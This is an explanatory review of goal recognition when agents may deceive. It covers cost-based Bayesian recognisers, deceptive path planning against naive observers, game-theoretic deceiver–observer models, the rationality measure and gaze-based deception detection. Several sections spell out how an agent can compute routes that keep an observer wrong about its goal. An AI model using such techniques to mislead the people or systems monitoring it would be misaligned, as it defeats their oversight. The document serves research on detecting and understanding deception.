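# Goal recognition when the observer expects deception: recognisers and games between deceivers and observers

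## How does an observer infer a goal, and how can an agent mislead it?

Goal recognition is the task of inferring, from an agent's actions, which of several candidate goals it is pursuing. The observer may be a person or a program, and the agent may be a pedestrian, a vehicle, a robot arm or an intruder in a computer network. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on the problem since the 1980s. Uses of goal recognition include airport surveillance, smart homes for people with cognitive impairments, and predicting when another driver is about to change lanes.

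Some agents have a reason to hide where they are going. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina describe a convoy escorting an important passenger to one of five possible destinations, while an observer tries to learn which one in order to send an assassin there. The convoy wants a route that keeps the observer wrong, or at least unsure, about the destination until it is too late to act. Most work on such routes assumes that the observer does not suspect deception. An observer who expects it is harder to mislead, and analysing that case requires both a theory of how observers infer goals and some game theory.

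### The recognition problem

Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, define goal recognition for travel across a map. The domain is a network of locations, with a cost for each move between neighbouring ones. The observer knows the start location, a set of candidate goals, and a sequence of places where it has seen the agent, possibly with gaps between them. It also has a prior probability for each goal, assigned before any observations. A solution is a new probability for each goal given the observations. The same scheme works outside navigation if locations are treated as states of the world and moves as actions. In a kitchen, for example, the goal might be a finished meal and the observations a few of the cooking steps.

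Masters and Vered's survey of the assumptions behind this research, *What's the Context?*, sorts recognition problems by the agent's attitude to its observer. In keyhole recognition, the agent is unaware of the observer or unaffected by it. In intended recognition, the agent cooperates and tries to make its goal plain. In deceptive or adversarial recognition, it tries to obscure its goal or suggest a different one. These labels describe the observer's view of the situation, which can be wrong. The survey calls an observer naive if it always believes it is doing keyhole recognition. Such an observer assumes that whatever the agent does is roughly the most efficient way to reach its real goal. A strategic observer considers what a deceiver would have done with each possible goal and interprets the behaviour accordingly.

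### From costs to probabilities

Early recognition systems compared the agent's actions with a library of stored plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) treated recognition as planning in reverse and replaced the library with a planner, a program that searches for an efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal. The planner generates the plans an agent might be following as the observer needs them. In the first version of the method, the observer keeps a candidate goal only if at least one optimal plan for it fits the observations. In one example, an agent rearranges lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", and the observer sees it take T off A, take R off E and pick up T. Spelling "tray" takes at least 14 moves, and a 14-move plan can include those three actions. The other two words also take at least 14 moves, but they take more than 14 if the plan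 includes the three actions, so the observer rules them out.

This filter is brittle. An agent that takes a single wasteful step can eliminate every candidate, its real goal among them. A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the filter with a ranking, and most later work builds on that version. They begin with Bayes' rule:

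P(G | O) = α · P(O | G) · P(G)

P(G) is the prior probability of goal G. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent pursuing G would produce the observations O. The constant α makes the results add up to 1. The priors come with the problem, so the work lies in finding the likelihoods, and for these Ramírez and Geffner use two costs per goal. Write c(G, O) for the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G and includes the observed actions, and c(G, not O) for the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches G but departs from them somewhere. They suppose that the probability of a plan falls off exponentially as its cost rises (a Boltzmann distribution, borrowed from physics):

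P(O | G) is proportional to e^(−β · c(G, O))

P(not O | G) is proportional to e^(−β · c(G, not O))

An agent either complies with O or does not, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. Dividing the first expression by the sum of both gives

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + e^(β · Δ)), with Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O).

The cost difference Δ is the cost of reaching G with the observed actions minus the cost of reaching it without them. If the two costs are equal, Δ is 0 and the likelihood is one half. If the observed actions were a detour, Δ is positive and the likelihood falls towards 0. If avoiding them would have meant a detour, Δ is negative and the likelihood rises above one half. The positive rate parameter β sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to keep costs low. When β is near 0, costs hardly matter and all goals give the observed actions almost the same likelihood. When β is large,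 even a small detour makes the likelihood very low.

The derivation assumes that agents favour lower-cost plans, which is a reasonable rule of thumb. It also uses the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations to stand in for all the plans that fit, and does the same for the plans that don't fit. Ramírez and Geffner point out that this approximation can be wrong. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one fits the observations, the formula treats fitting and not fitting as equally likely, although not fitting should be three times as likely.

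They tested the method on six kinds of problem, including block stacking, parcel logistics and network intrusion. With 30% of the agent's actions visible and a planner that finds optimal plans, the real goal was among the top-ranked candidates in every trial for five kinds of problem and in 93% of trials for the sixth, which was set in a kitchen. These are good results, but the observations all came from plans generated simply to reach the hidden goal. Some of the plans were inefficient, but none were designed to mislead.

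### A worked example

An agent starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid seven squares wide and five high. It can move up, down, left or right, at a cost of 1 per move. The two candidate goals are in the top left and top right corners, each 7 moves away (3 sideways, 4 up). The priors are equal and β is 1.

The agent moves one square to the left. The shortest route to the left goal takes 7 moves whether or not it includes this move, so Δ = 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. The shortest route to the right goal takes 9 moves with this move and 7 without it, so Δ = 2 and the likelihood is 1 / (1 + e²), about 0.12. Scaling the two likelihoods to add up to 1 gives probabilities of 0.81 for the left goal and 0.19 for the right. After a second move to the left, the right goal's probability falls to 0.03.

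The result also depends on β and on the observer's initial belief. With β at 0.1 instead of 1, the first step left would have moved the observer only from 50–50 to about 53–47 in favour of the left goal. With β at 1 but an observer who was initially 80% sure of the right goal, the same step would have made the two goals almost equally likely, at 0.49 for the right and 0.51 for the left.

Masters and Sardina later proved that, for navigation, one can replace c(G, not O) with the lowest cost of reaching the goal by any route. This gives the same answer in all but one special case, in less than half the time. Ranking the goals doesn't even require knowing the route so far, because the cost already incurred is the same for every goal. The observer need only compare, for each goal, the cost of reaching it from the current location minus the cost of reaching it from the start. An observer could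 therefore work out the most probable goal for every square in advance and mark it on the map.

A deceiver can colour in the same map.

### Turning the formula around

Suppose the agent's real goal is the top right corner and it knows the observer uses this formula. Before moving, the agent can calculate what the observer will conclude from any route. The table shows two routes. On the first, the agent goes two squares left, up to the top row, then all the way across to the right. On the second, it goes straight up the middle and turns right at the top.

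| Position | Δ, left goal | Δ, right goal | Probability of right (real) goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Via the left: after two moves left | 0 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Via the left: on reaching the top row | 0 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Via the left: back at the middle column | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Via the left: one square further right | 6 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Up the middle: on reaching the top row | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Up the middle: one square further right | 2 | 0 | 0.81 |

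Going via the left takes 11 moves, and for most of them the observer is almost certain of the wrong goal. Going up the middle takes 7, the same as an honest shortest route, and the observer stays undecided until the agent turns.

These are small cases of the two forms of deceptive motion that Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) defined mathematically in *Deceptive robot motion*. They first asked six novices and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot on a screen. The novices exaggerated the motion towards the other goal in 67% of cases, kept the path ambiguous for as long as possible in about 5%, and switched back and forth between the goals in 14%.

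The researchers then gave the robot a model of its observer. The model is a close relative of the Ramírez and Geffner formula: a goal becomes less probable as the cost of the motion so far, plus the cheapest way of finishing from here, exceeds the cheapest way of reaching that goal from the start. With this model in place, each strategy becomes an optimisation problem over whole trajectories:

- Exaggeration chooses the trajectory that maximises the probability of a decoy goal, added up over the duration of the motion.
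- Ambiguity chooses the trajectory that minimises the gap between the probability of the real goal and that of the other goal, again added up over the motion.

With only two candidate goals, making the decoy as probable as possible also makes the real goal as improbable as possible. By that measure, exaggeration works better than ambiguity, which can at best hold the observer at 50–50. But the measure ignores the extra distance, and on the grid above the detour makes the trip more than 50% longer.

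Masters and Sardina wanted a test that one could apply to a single step. Under their 2017 criterion a step is truthful if the real goal is at that moment strictly more probable, in the observer's eyes, than every other candidate. Otherwise the step is deceptive. A tie therefore counts as deception, and both routes in the table are deceptive as far as the middle of the top row. Neither could have kept it up for longer. For an observer of this kind there is a radius around the real goal inside which every step is truthful, however the agent got there, and one can find it from three distances. Add the distance between real goal and decoy to the distance from start to real goal, subtract the distance from start to decoy, and halve the result. On the grid that is (6 + 7 − 7) / 2 = 3, which is how far the middle of the top row lies from the right-hand corner. (With several decoys, the smallest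 such figure counts.)

Masters and Sardina measured how much longer paths become when they stay deceptive all the way to that radius. They used 50 problems on video game maps, each with three candidate goals besides the real one. The shortest paths had an average length of 215.9, while walking to a decoy first and then to the real goal averaged 375.2. A search that refused to enter any truthful square outside the radius found paths averaging 248.7, about 15% longer than the shortest, and these were deceptive at every point tested. Halfway to the radius, 40% of the shortest paths had not yet revealed the real goal either, although they weren't planned to deceive.

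A naive observer is therefore easy to fool. However, the planning problem includes a model of the observer, and "deceptive" means deceptive to that observer. In their conclusion, Masters and Sardina list the observer's naivety as a simplifying assumption and defend it as reasonable for first or one-off encounters. Their model observer also expects the agent to act efficiently. Masters and Sardina (2019) later showed, in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, that the formula behaves oddly when an agent's behaviour is inefficient for every goal.

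### When the observer knows the trick

If the observer in the grid example also knows that agents tend to exaggerate, it will take a move to the left as evidence for the right-hand goal. A deceiver who foresees this should move right, straight towards its real goal, so that the observer wrongly infers the left-hand one. But an observer who foresees that should take the move at face value. Participants in the robot study noticed this problem too. One of them, whom Dragan and colleagues had asked to reach deceptively for one of two objects on a table, remarked that in a game exaggerated motion would make an opponent suspicious.

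Game theory is the standard tool for this kind of circular reasoning. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and numerical payoffs that represent how much each player values each outcome. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs in every outcome add up to zero, so whatever one side gains the other loses. Dragan and colleagues model the robot's problem as a zero-sum game. The robot either conveys its real goal or "lies" by conveying the decoy. The human either trusts the motion or distrusts it and infers the other goal. A correct inference is worth 1 to the human and −1 to the robot, and a wrong one is worth the reverse. In each cell, the human's payoff comes first.

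| | Robot is truthful | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Human trusts** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Human distrusts** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The structure is the same as in matching pennies, a game in which two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ.

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. The human's best response to a robot that always lies is to distrust it, and the robot's best response to a human who always distrusts it is to tell the truth. The human's best response to a truthful robot is to trust it, and the robot's best response to a trusting human is to lie. So no cell of the table is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone.

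The solution is a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. If the robot lies with probability p, a human who trusts it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, and one who distrusts it earns 2p − 1. The human does better by trusting if p is below one half and by distrusting if p is above one half, and has nothing to exploit only when p equals one half. The same reasoning applies to the human's choice, so in equilibrium both sides choose at random with even odds, and each earns 0 on average. The robot's motion then carries no information, so watching it does not raise the human's average payoff.

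The odds are even because the payoffs are symmetrical. Suppose instead that when the human trusts a lie, the human loses 3 rather than 1 and the robot gains 3. Trusting now gives the human an expected payoff of 1 − 4p and distrusting still gives 2p − 1, and the two are equal when p is one third. The robot lies less often than before, even though a successful lie gains it more. The larger gain does not make lying better than telling the truth, because the human now trusts only a third of the time and a lie is less likely to succeed. In a mixed equilibrium like this one, each player's probabilities make the opponent's two options equally good, so they depend on the opponent's payoffs and not on the player's own.

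The little table leaves out the observer's uncertainty about which goal is real. Game theorists model this with a Bayesian game, in which each player has a type, meaning its private information. Here the type is usually the real goal. On the grid, the deceiver has two types, one heading for the left corner and one for the right, and its strategy must specify what each type would do. The observer still starts with a prior over the types and updates it by Bayes' rule, but a strategic observer computes the likelihoods P(O | G) from the deceiver's strategy, rather than from route costs as a naive observer does.

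The strategic observer can then draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Suppose right-bound agents open with a move to the left 80% of the time, because they like to exaggerate, and left-bound agents do so 40% of the time. With equal priors, the observer who sees a move to the left gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds, compared with 0.19 under the cost-based formula.

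That calculation takes the deceiver's habits as known. In equilibrium, each type's behaviour must be a best response to how the observer will react to it, and the observer's reaction must be a best response to the behaviour of both types. The game also changes if the observer can commit to a reaction in advance instead of choosing one after seeing the behaviour.

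## Can a recogniser notice that behaviour fits no goal?

An observer can guard against deception without modelling the deceiver. It keeps the cost-based formula, which assumes that agents favour low-cost plans, and watches for signs that this assumption no longer holds. Masters and Sardina developed this approach for agents that may be deceptive, drunk, or working with costs the observer did not anticipate. They argue that in all these cases the observer should become less sure of its prediction as the behaviour gets stranger, and in the extreme case should treat all goals as equally probable. The formulas in use at the time did not do this.

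### Waste that counts against every goal

An observer who doesn't know the goal can't easily tell whether behaviour is inefficient. Masters and Sardina give the example of a cook who might be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes and filling a pan with water is wasted effort if the goal is fried eggs, but efficient if it is boiled potatoes. Heating the oven is inefficient whatever the goal, because it helps with none of the three dishes. Getting out the frying pan, then peeling potatoes, then opening a can of soup is also inefficient, because some of those steps are unnecessary whichever dish the cook is making.

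Two definitions make this precise. As before, c(G, O) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches goal G and includes the observed actions O.

- Observations O′ are *strictly less rational* than observations O if c(G, O′) is greater than c(G, O) for every candidate goal G.
- They are *uniformly less rational* if, in addition, the extra cost c(G, O′) − c(G, O) is the same for every goal.

Walking in a circle back to the same spot is less rational than standing still, whatever the agent's goal, because it adds the length of the circle to every possible journey. A zigzag can have the same effect if it brings the agent closer to all the goals by the same amount but takes a longer path than necessary.

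"Rational" here only means sensitive to cost. Behaviour can also be wasteful for every candidate goal because the real goal isn't on the observer's list. For example, the cook with the hot oven may be baking a cake, which the observer didn't list.

### How the older formulas respond to waste

In the worked example on the small grid, the Ramírez and Geffner formula with β = 1 gave the left goal a probability of 0.81 after one move to the left. If the agent then steps back to the right and left again, it ends up in the same place but has wasted two moves, which adds 2 to the cost difference Δ of both goals. The left goal's probability rises to 0.87. Two more wasted moves raise it to 0.88.

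Masters and Sardina prove that if one goal is more probable than all the others, replacing the observations with uniformly less rational ones always raises the probability that the formula gives that goal. The cause is the 1 in the denominator of the likelihood, 1 / (1 + e^Δ). Without it, the likelihood would be 1 / e^Δ, and adding the same amount to every Δ would divide every likelihood by the same number. Scaling the results to add up to 1 would then cancel the change.

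The extra 1 in the formula lowers each likelihood by a proportion of 1 / (1 + e^Δ), so the leading goal, which has the smallest Δ, gets the largest cut. On the grid, after the first move left, the left goal's likelihood is cut by 50% and the right goal's by 12%. After two wasted moves, the cuts are 12% and 2%. Since most of the leading goal's larger cut has gone, its share rises towards the value it would have without the 1.

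The rise in probability is often small. Masters and Sardina give an example on a larger grid, with diagonal moves and three goals. The agent takes an efficient path towards one goal as far as a certain square, then walks in loops that keep bringing it back there. At β = 1, the goal's probability rises from 0.97 on the first visit to 0.98 on the second and then barely changes. At β = 0.1, it rises from 0.42 to 0.48 over ten visits. Increases this small would rarely change an observer's decision. The more serious problem is that the probability does not fall, even though by the tenth visit the agent has plainly stopped following any efficient route to the goal.

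Mor Vered, Gal Kaminka and Sivan Biham had proposed a different formula for recognising continuous motion. It scores each goal by dividing the optimal cost of reaching it by c(G, O), then scales the scores to add up to 1. Before scaling, a goal scores 1 if the agent is on an optimal path to it, and less if the agent's path is wasteful. They chose this ratio because it performed best of three candidate rules when compared with human judgments.

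The ratio is biased towards distant goals. Suppose one goal is 10 moves from the start and another is 20 moves away in the opposite direction. An agent wastes 90 moves at the start and then walks straight to the near goal, travelling 100 moves in total. The near goal's score is 10/100, or 0.10. The far goal is another 30 moves away, so its score is 20/130, or about 0.15. Although the agent is standing on the near goal, the formula gives the far one a probability of 61%. Masters and Sardina prove that for any two goals with different optimal costs, enough uniform waste makes the one with the higher optimal cost more probable. When their example agent looped twice at its starting point, the probability of the most distant of the three goals rose from 0.33 to 0.37.

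Both formulas handle a zigzagging agent badly. In another example on the same grid, the agent heads towards one goal, veers towards another and keeps changing direction. At β = 1, the Ramírez and Geffner formula gives one goal a probability of 0.98 and, about six steps later, gives a different goal more than 0.99. An observer that acted whenever a probability passed 0.9 would have drawn two incompatible conclusions. The ratio formula gives flatter probabilities throughout, with no goal above 0.5 even while the agent is still on an efficient path, so an observer that acted only above 0.5 would never act.

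### Turning waste into doubt

Although the ratio is a poor guide to which goal the agent is pursuing, its highest value is useful for another purpose. Masters and Sardina call it the rationality measure, RM:

RM = the largest value, over all candidate goals G, of (optimal cost of reaching G) / c(G, O)

RM is 1 as long as the behaviour is optimal for at least one goal, and falls only when the behaviour is wasteful for all of them. An RM of 0.5 means that even under the interpretation most favourable to the agent, its journey will cost twice as much as it needed to.

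They then use RM to set the rate parameter β, which earlier work had left to the system's developer:

P(G | O) = α · e^(−β · Δ), with β = RM^γ

The positive constant γ, which Masters and Sardina set to 2 in their examples, determines how quickly confidence falls as waste accumulates. The formula also drops the troublesome 1 from the denominator. Masters and Sardina call the formula self-modulating because the observer needs no separate procedure for detecting odd behaviour. When RM is 1, β is 1 and the formula gives a confident answer. As RM approaches 0, so does β, and the probabilities even out.

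For the agent shuffling back and forth on the small grid, the two formulas compare as follows.

| Wasted moves | RM | Left goal, original formula (β = 1) | Left goal, self-modulating formula (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

In Masters and Sardina's looping example, the leading goal's probability falls from 0.98 on the first visit to 0.58 on the second, 0.43 on the third and 0.34 on the tenth, when the three goals are almost equally probable. In the zigzag example, the gap between the most and least probable goals shrinks to 0.07 by the end of the path, compared with 0.58 under the original formula.

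Masters and Sardina prove that the new formula always ranks the goals in the same order as the old one, so it changes only how sure the observer is. On the zigzag path, the leading goal therefore changes just as often as before. The top probability drops from 0.98 to 0.63 to 0.39, then rises to 0.60 and ends at 0.36. An observer that waits for 0.75 before acting would avoid the later reversals, but one that acts at 0.6 would still commit to three predictions in turn, the last for the same goal as the first.

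Uniform waste always lowers the probability of the leading goal, but the paper's final theorem is too strong. It states that strictly less rational observations bring the probabilities of any two distinguishable goals closer together. The paper's own looping example contradicts this. The two less likely goals have probabilities of 0.0156 and 0.0001 on the first visit and 0.29 and 0.13 on the second, so the gap between them grows tenfold.

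The formula is also sensitive to the scale of the map. Redrawing the small grid with squares a tenth as wide makes every Δ ten times as large, but RM stays the same because it is a ratio of costs. The same journey, including the wasteful shuffle, would then give the left goal a probability above 0.999 instead of 0.77. The developer would have to choose γ or rescale the costs to suit the domain, which is much like having to choose β.

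*Expecting the unexpected*, the 2021 journal version by Masters and Sardina, reports another benefit of dropping the 1. With the plain exponential, their earlier shortcut for navigation, which ignores the route so far, gives identical probabilities, not just the same ranking. However, the observer still needs the total cost so far to calculate RM.

### An efficient path to the wrong goal

RM detects behaviour that is wasteful for every goal. A good decoy path is efficient for one of them.

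Take the deceptive route from the worked example, in which the agent goes via the left to reach its real goal on the right.

| Position | RM | Right (real) goal, original formula (β = 1) | Right (real) goal, self-modulating formula (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two moves left | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| On reaching the top row | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Back at the middle column | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
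| One square further right | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| At the right-hand corner | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

While the agent heads for the decoy, its behaviour is perfectly efficient for that goal, so RM stays at 1 and the self-modulating formula gives the decoy a slightly higher probability than the original formula does. RM begins to fall when the agent turns around. By the time the agent is clearly approaching its real goal, the earlier detour is lowering the probability that the self-modulating formula gives to that goal. Against this deceiver, the self-modulating formula never does better than the original in the table, and mostly does worse.

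An agent can stay ambiguous without lowering RM. The route straight up the middle has no wasted steps, so RM stays at 1 throughout.

More generally, a deceiver that can take only a limited detour cannot raise much suspicion. If its whole journey, including the deception, costs L, then c(G, O) for the real goal is at most L, because that journey is one way of completing the observed actions and reaching the goal. RM therefore never falls below the real goal's optimal cost divided by L. The deceptive paths that Masters and Sardina generated on video game maps averaged about 15% longer than the shortest paths, and a path of that length keeps RM at roughly 0.87 or higher. Walking all the way to a decoy first would still leave RM at about 0.58.

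A deceiver who can accept more waste can also lower the observer's confidence on purpose. RM covers the agent's entire history and cannot rise once it has fallen. If the agent on the small grid makes one move left, shuffles for 20 moves and then walks directly to the left corner, the self-modulating formula gives that corner a probability of only 0.60 when the agent arrives. Masters and Sardina leave open how to restore confidence when an erratic agent seems to be back on track. An observer could calculate RM over recent moves only, but then a deceiver could wait for the earlier waste to drop out of the calculation.

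Lower confidence does stop the observer from committing to a prediction on poor grounds. Masters and Sardina also suggest that a low RM could prompt a closer look by a person, or carry over to the next sighting of the same agent. A low RM is useful against clumsy deception. They cite an experiment by Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson in which people who drew paths intended to deceive typically produced very wasteful spirals and zigzags. Researchers have since adapted the idea to people's gaze. But a low RM doesn't distinguish a deceiver from someone who is drunk, and a flat distribution doesn't help a defender choose which target to protect. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026) that a goal recogniser faced with non-rational behaviour can flag the problem but not solve it. They add that almost any behaviour may turn out in retrospect to have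 been deceptive.

Their own experiment suggests that human suspicion depends on more than wasted effort. Thirty people watched animated agents in a warehouse, a hospital and a delivery network. They could press one button when an agent seemed suspicious and then another to stop it. Some agents loitered, going directly to the neighbourhood of a dangerous goal and then moving at random. Deceptive agents repeatedly covered half the remaining distance to the dangerous goal and then made a purposeful trip to some random spot. Those trips usually waste effort whatever the goal is, so RM would tend to fall. Yet participants took 30 steps on average to flag a deceptive agent and 22 to flag a loiterer, even though the researchers had told them that the agents knew they might be watched. Participants also stayed suspicious of loiterers longest before stopping them, with about eight actions between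 the two button presses, compared with about four for deceptive agents. The results varied widely around these averages, but the difference in time to suspicion remained when the researchers allowed for plan length.

### Explaining the waste instead

RM treats all inefficient behaviour as a reason for doubt, but inefficient behaviour can also be evidence of the agent's goal. Suppose an agent in a maze collects a key, walks to a locked door, finds that the door needs another key and goes back for it. The trip was inefficient, but it may show clearly which door the agent wants to open. To use this evidence, the observer needs a model of how agents make such mistakes.

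*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) builds a recogniser around a model agent that plans in stages instead of working out a complete plan in advance. The agent draws a random limit on how many possible situations it will consider, then looks for a promising partial plan within that limit. The search is partly random but favours options with a low estimated cost. The agent carries out the partial plan and, when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, draws a new limit and plans again. Such an agent can take a wrong turn because it didn't look far enough ahead.

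The observer maintains a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan that an agent with that goal might have made. When a new observation arrives, the observer extends any plan that has run out by running the same limited search as the agent, then reweights each hypothesis according to how well it predicted the observation. It can occasionally discard poor hypotheses and copy good ones. The probability of a goal is the total weight of the hypotheses that share it. Because the observer plans only as far as the agent has gone, it doesn't have to compute a full solution for every goal at the start.

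This approach can also recognise a goal that the agent fails to reach. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' mazes, an agent that wants a blue gem uses its only key on the first door in the way, and can then never reach the gem. A recogniser that relies on the cost of completing each goal would rule out the blue gem, because no plan can now achieve it. Their observer instead identifies the blue gem as the goal when the agent opens the door, because a short-sighted agent that wanted the gem would do that.

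The researchers compared the method with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the agent knows the best course of action but makes random slips in carrying it out. After three quarters of each trajectory, the new method ranked the real goal first in 67% of cases in a taxi problem with three goals, compared with 92% for the baseline. The figures were 74% and 33% in the gem mazes (three goals), 91% and 56% in a word-spelling problem (five goals), and 87% and 5% in a network intrusion problem (20 goals). Much of the difference arose because the baseline's calculations failed to converge in the large domains. When the researchers gave the baseline advance access to the trajectories it would have to interpret, it scored 86%, 80%, 96% and 100% on the four problems, in the same order. The results are stronger evidence that the method is practical than that its model of mistakes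 is right.

A comparison with people gives better evidence for the model. Eight participants judged the goals behind ten maze trajectories, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with the new method's and at 0.51 with the baseline's, despite the baseline's advance access. The baseline went wrong when agents turned back, because it assumes that agents make random slips and so may undo their last few moves for no reason. The new method treated turning back as a sign that the agent had noticed a mistake. It also worked on plans it had not generated. On mazes and word problems solved by five volunteers, it ranked the real goal first in 79% and 73% of cases, respectively, three quarters of the way through.

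However, all of these agents were honestly trying to reach their goals. The model has no hypothesis in which an agent takes a wrong turn because someone is watching, so it would treat a feigned mistake as a real one. An agent that wants the blue gem could first fetch a key that is useful only for the yellow one, and the model would count this as evidence for yellow. The model would revise its estimate when the agent turned back, but a deceiver may only need to mislead it until then.

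A recogniser can also account for odd behaviour by learning it from examples. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who can walk to a grocery store by two equally short routes, east then north or north then east, and always goes north first to pass through a park. The person's workplace is to the southeast. If the person leaves home heading east, a cost-based recogniser assigns the store and the workplace equal probability, while anyone who knows the habit would expect the workplace. RM equals 1 on both routes, so it doesn't help either.

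GRAIL trains one policy for each candidate goal to imitate recorded trajectories for that goal. A policy is a function that predicts the agent's next action from its current situation. Given a new, incomplete trajectory, GRAIL selects the goal whose policy predicts the observed actions with the smallest average squared error. The researchers tried three methods of imitation. The simplest is behavioural cloning, which just learns to predict the recorded actions.

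The test of the park scenario used a small grid with two goals and simulated agents that had a fixed preference among equally short routes. Given between 20% and 40% of a trajectory, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal every time. The comparison system, GRAQL, learns by trial and error how to reach each goal efficiently and has no information about the agent's habits. Its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was between about 0.3 and 0.5, no better than guessing.

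In another test, the simulated agents turned around and back again before every move without changing their path. These extra turns count equally against every goal, and RM would lower the observer's confidence because of them. A recogniser that has seen the agents' habits can ignore them. With six candidate goals and 30% of the trajectory visible, behavioural cloning had an F1 score of 0.84 and GRAQL had 0.57. With four goals, the scores were 1.00 and 0.81. Behavioural cloning loses this advantage when agents take the shortest path. With four goals and 30% visible, it then scored 0.93 and GRAQL scored 0.97.

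GRAIL could in principle learn a deceiver's habits in the same way. Given enough recordings of agents that went left on their way to the right-hand goal, it would treat a move left as evidence for that goal. Elhadad and colleagues did not test this, and their simulated agents never changed their behaviour in response to the recogniser. The method also requires recordings labelled with the agent's real goal, seven per goal in the grid experiments and 150 in experiments with a simulated robot arm. A deceptive agent is unlikely to provide them, and if it knows its past routes were recorded, it has a reason to take a different route next time.

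## How are deceptive people recognised, and how are human observers fooled?

A person who disguises their route may still glance at their destination. Earlier recognisers combined eye movements with physical movements, but were designed on the assumption that people don't use their gaze to deceive. Le, Singh and Miller (2021) dropped that assumption in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*.

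### Reading gaze that may be deceptive

The older gaze model gives each candidate goal a score based on how often and how long the player looks at it. It scales the scores to add up to 1 and multiplies them by the likelihoods from the cost-based formula. A player who stares at a decoy therefore raises the probability that the model assigns to the decoy.

Le and colleagues add two measures. The honesty degree of a goal, h, falls as the person looks at it for longer:

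h = 1 / (1 + e^(0.05 · (d − 350)))

Here d is the viewing time in milliseconds. People's eyes usually rest on one point for about 300 milliseconds, and the researchers treat much longer stares as a sign of pretence. They cite penalty takers in football, who looked longer at the side they didn't shoot at. The honesty degree is 0.92 at 300 milliseconds and 0.08 at 400. (The argument is about the average length of a look, but the published formula adds up all the looks at a goal, so two ordinary glances are enough to exceed the threshold.)

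The visual acuity measure allows for people seeing a goal out of the corner of their eye. If someone looks suspiciously long at goal A, the model credits part of that time to each other goal B:

adjusted time for B = time on B + v · (1 − h of A) · time on A

The weight v rises from about 0.14 for a goal right beside the point of gaze to 1 for a goal 80 degrees away. Le and colleagues give distant goals more weight because a deceiver avoids looking at the real goal. This reverses the pattern of visual acuity, which is sharpest where the eyes are pointing.

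Suppose a player stares at a decoy for 1,000 milliseconds and glances at the real goal for 200. The real goal's share of the viewing time is 0.17. If v is 0.5, the real goal's adjusted time is 700 milliseconds and its share rises to 0.41. The model then multiplies each share by that goal's honesty degree, which is almost 0 for the decoy and almost 1 for the real goal. The real goal therefore ends up with nearly all the probability.

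Le and colleagues compare this last step to the rationality measure because both are meant to moderate the recogniser's confidence. However, the rationality measure only evens out the probabilities, while the honesty degree can reverse their order. Reversing the order helps when the player is lying, but the same calculation picks the wrong goal when an honest player looks at their destination for a second and glances elsewhere.

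In the first experiment, 30 people steered a vehicle across grid maps with three to six possible goals while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They played ten maps honestly, then ten in which they chose paths to deceive an imaginary observer. Before the last ten, the researchers told them their gaze would also be used to infer their goal, so they could try to mislead with their eyes as well. The table shows the probability each model assigned to the real goal, averaged over the whole game.

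| Evidence used | Honest path and gaze | Deceptive path, natural gaze | Deceptive path and gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements only | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Gaze at face value | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Gaze with deception measures | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Movements and gaze at face value | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Movements and gaze with deception measures | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

When players disguised their gaze, a recogniser that took gaze at face value did worse than one that ignored it. Adding the deception measures made up for this loss, but the result was no better than using movements alone. Gaze was more useful in the first fifth of each game, when adding it raised the real goal's probability in all three rounds. Adding the rationality measure to the full model lowered the real goal's probability in every round.

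The second set of data came from *Looks can be deceiving* (Newn, Allison and colleagues, 2018), which recorded 40 people playing Ticket to Ride, a board game in which players claim railway routes between cities and can block each other. Some players knew that their opponent could see where they were looking. Using only these players' movements, the recogniser assigned an average probability of 0.12 to the routes they went on to claim. Adding gaze at face value raised this to 0.45, and adding the deception measures raised it to 0.59. Le and colleagues suggest that gaze helped more here because the game is harder. Players have to look at the routes to plan a railway across North America, whereas they can memorise one square on a grid and never look at it again.

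### Does gaze still help once the deceiver knows about it?

Le and colleagues cite the Ticket to Ride study as evidence that players can't stop their gaze from revealing their goals, even when they know an opponent can see it. However, an article in The Conversation by researchers involved in this work reports that human opponents could infer a player's goals from gaze only if the player was unaware of the monitoring. Both could be right, since an algorithm may extract information from a recording that a person would miss on a live display.

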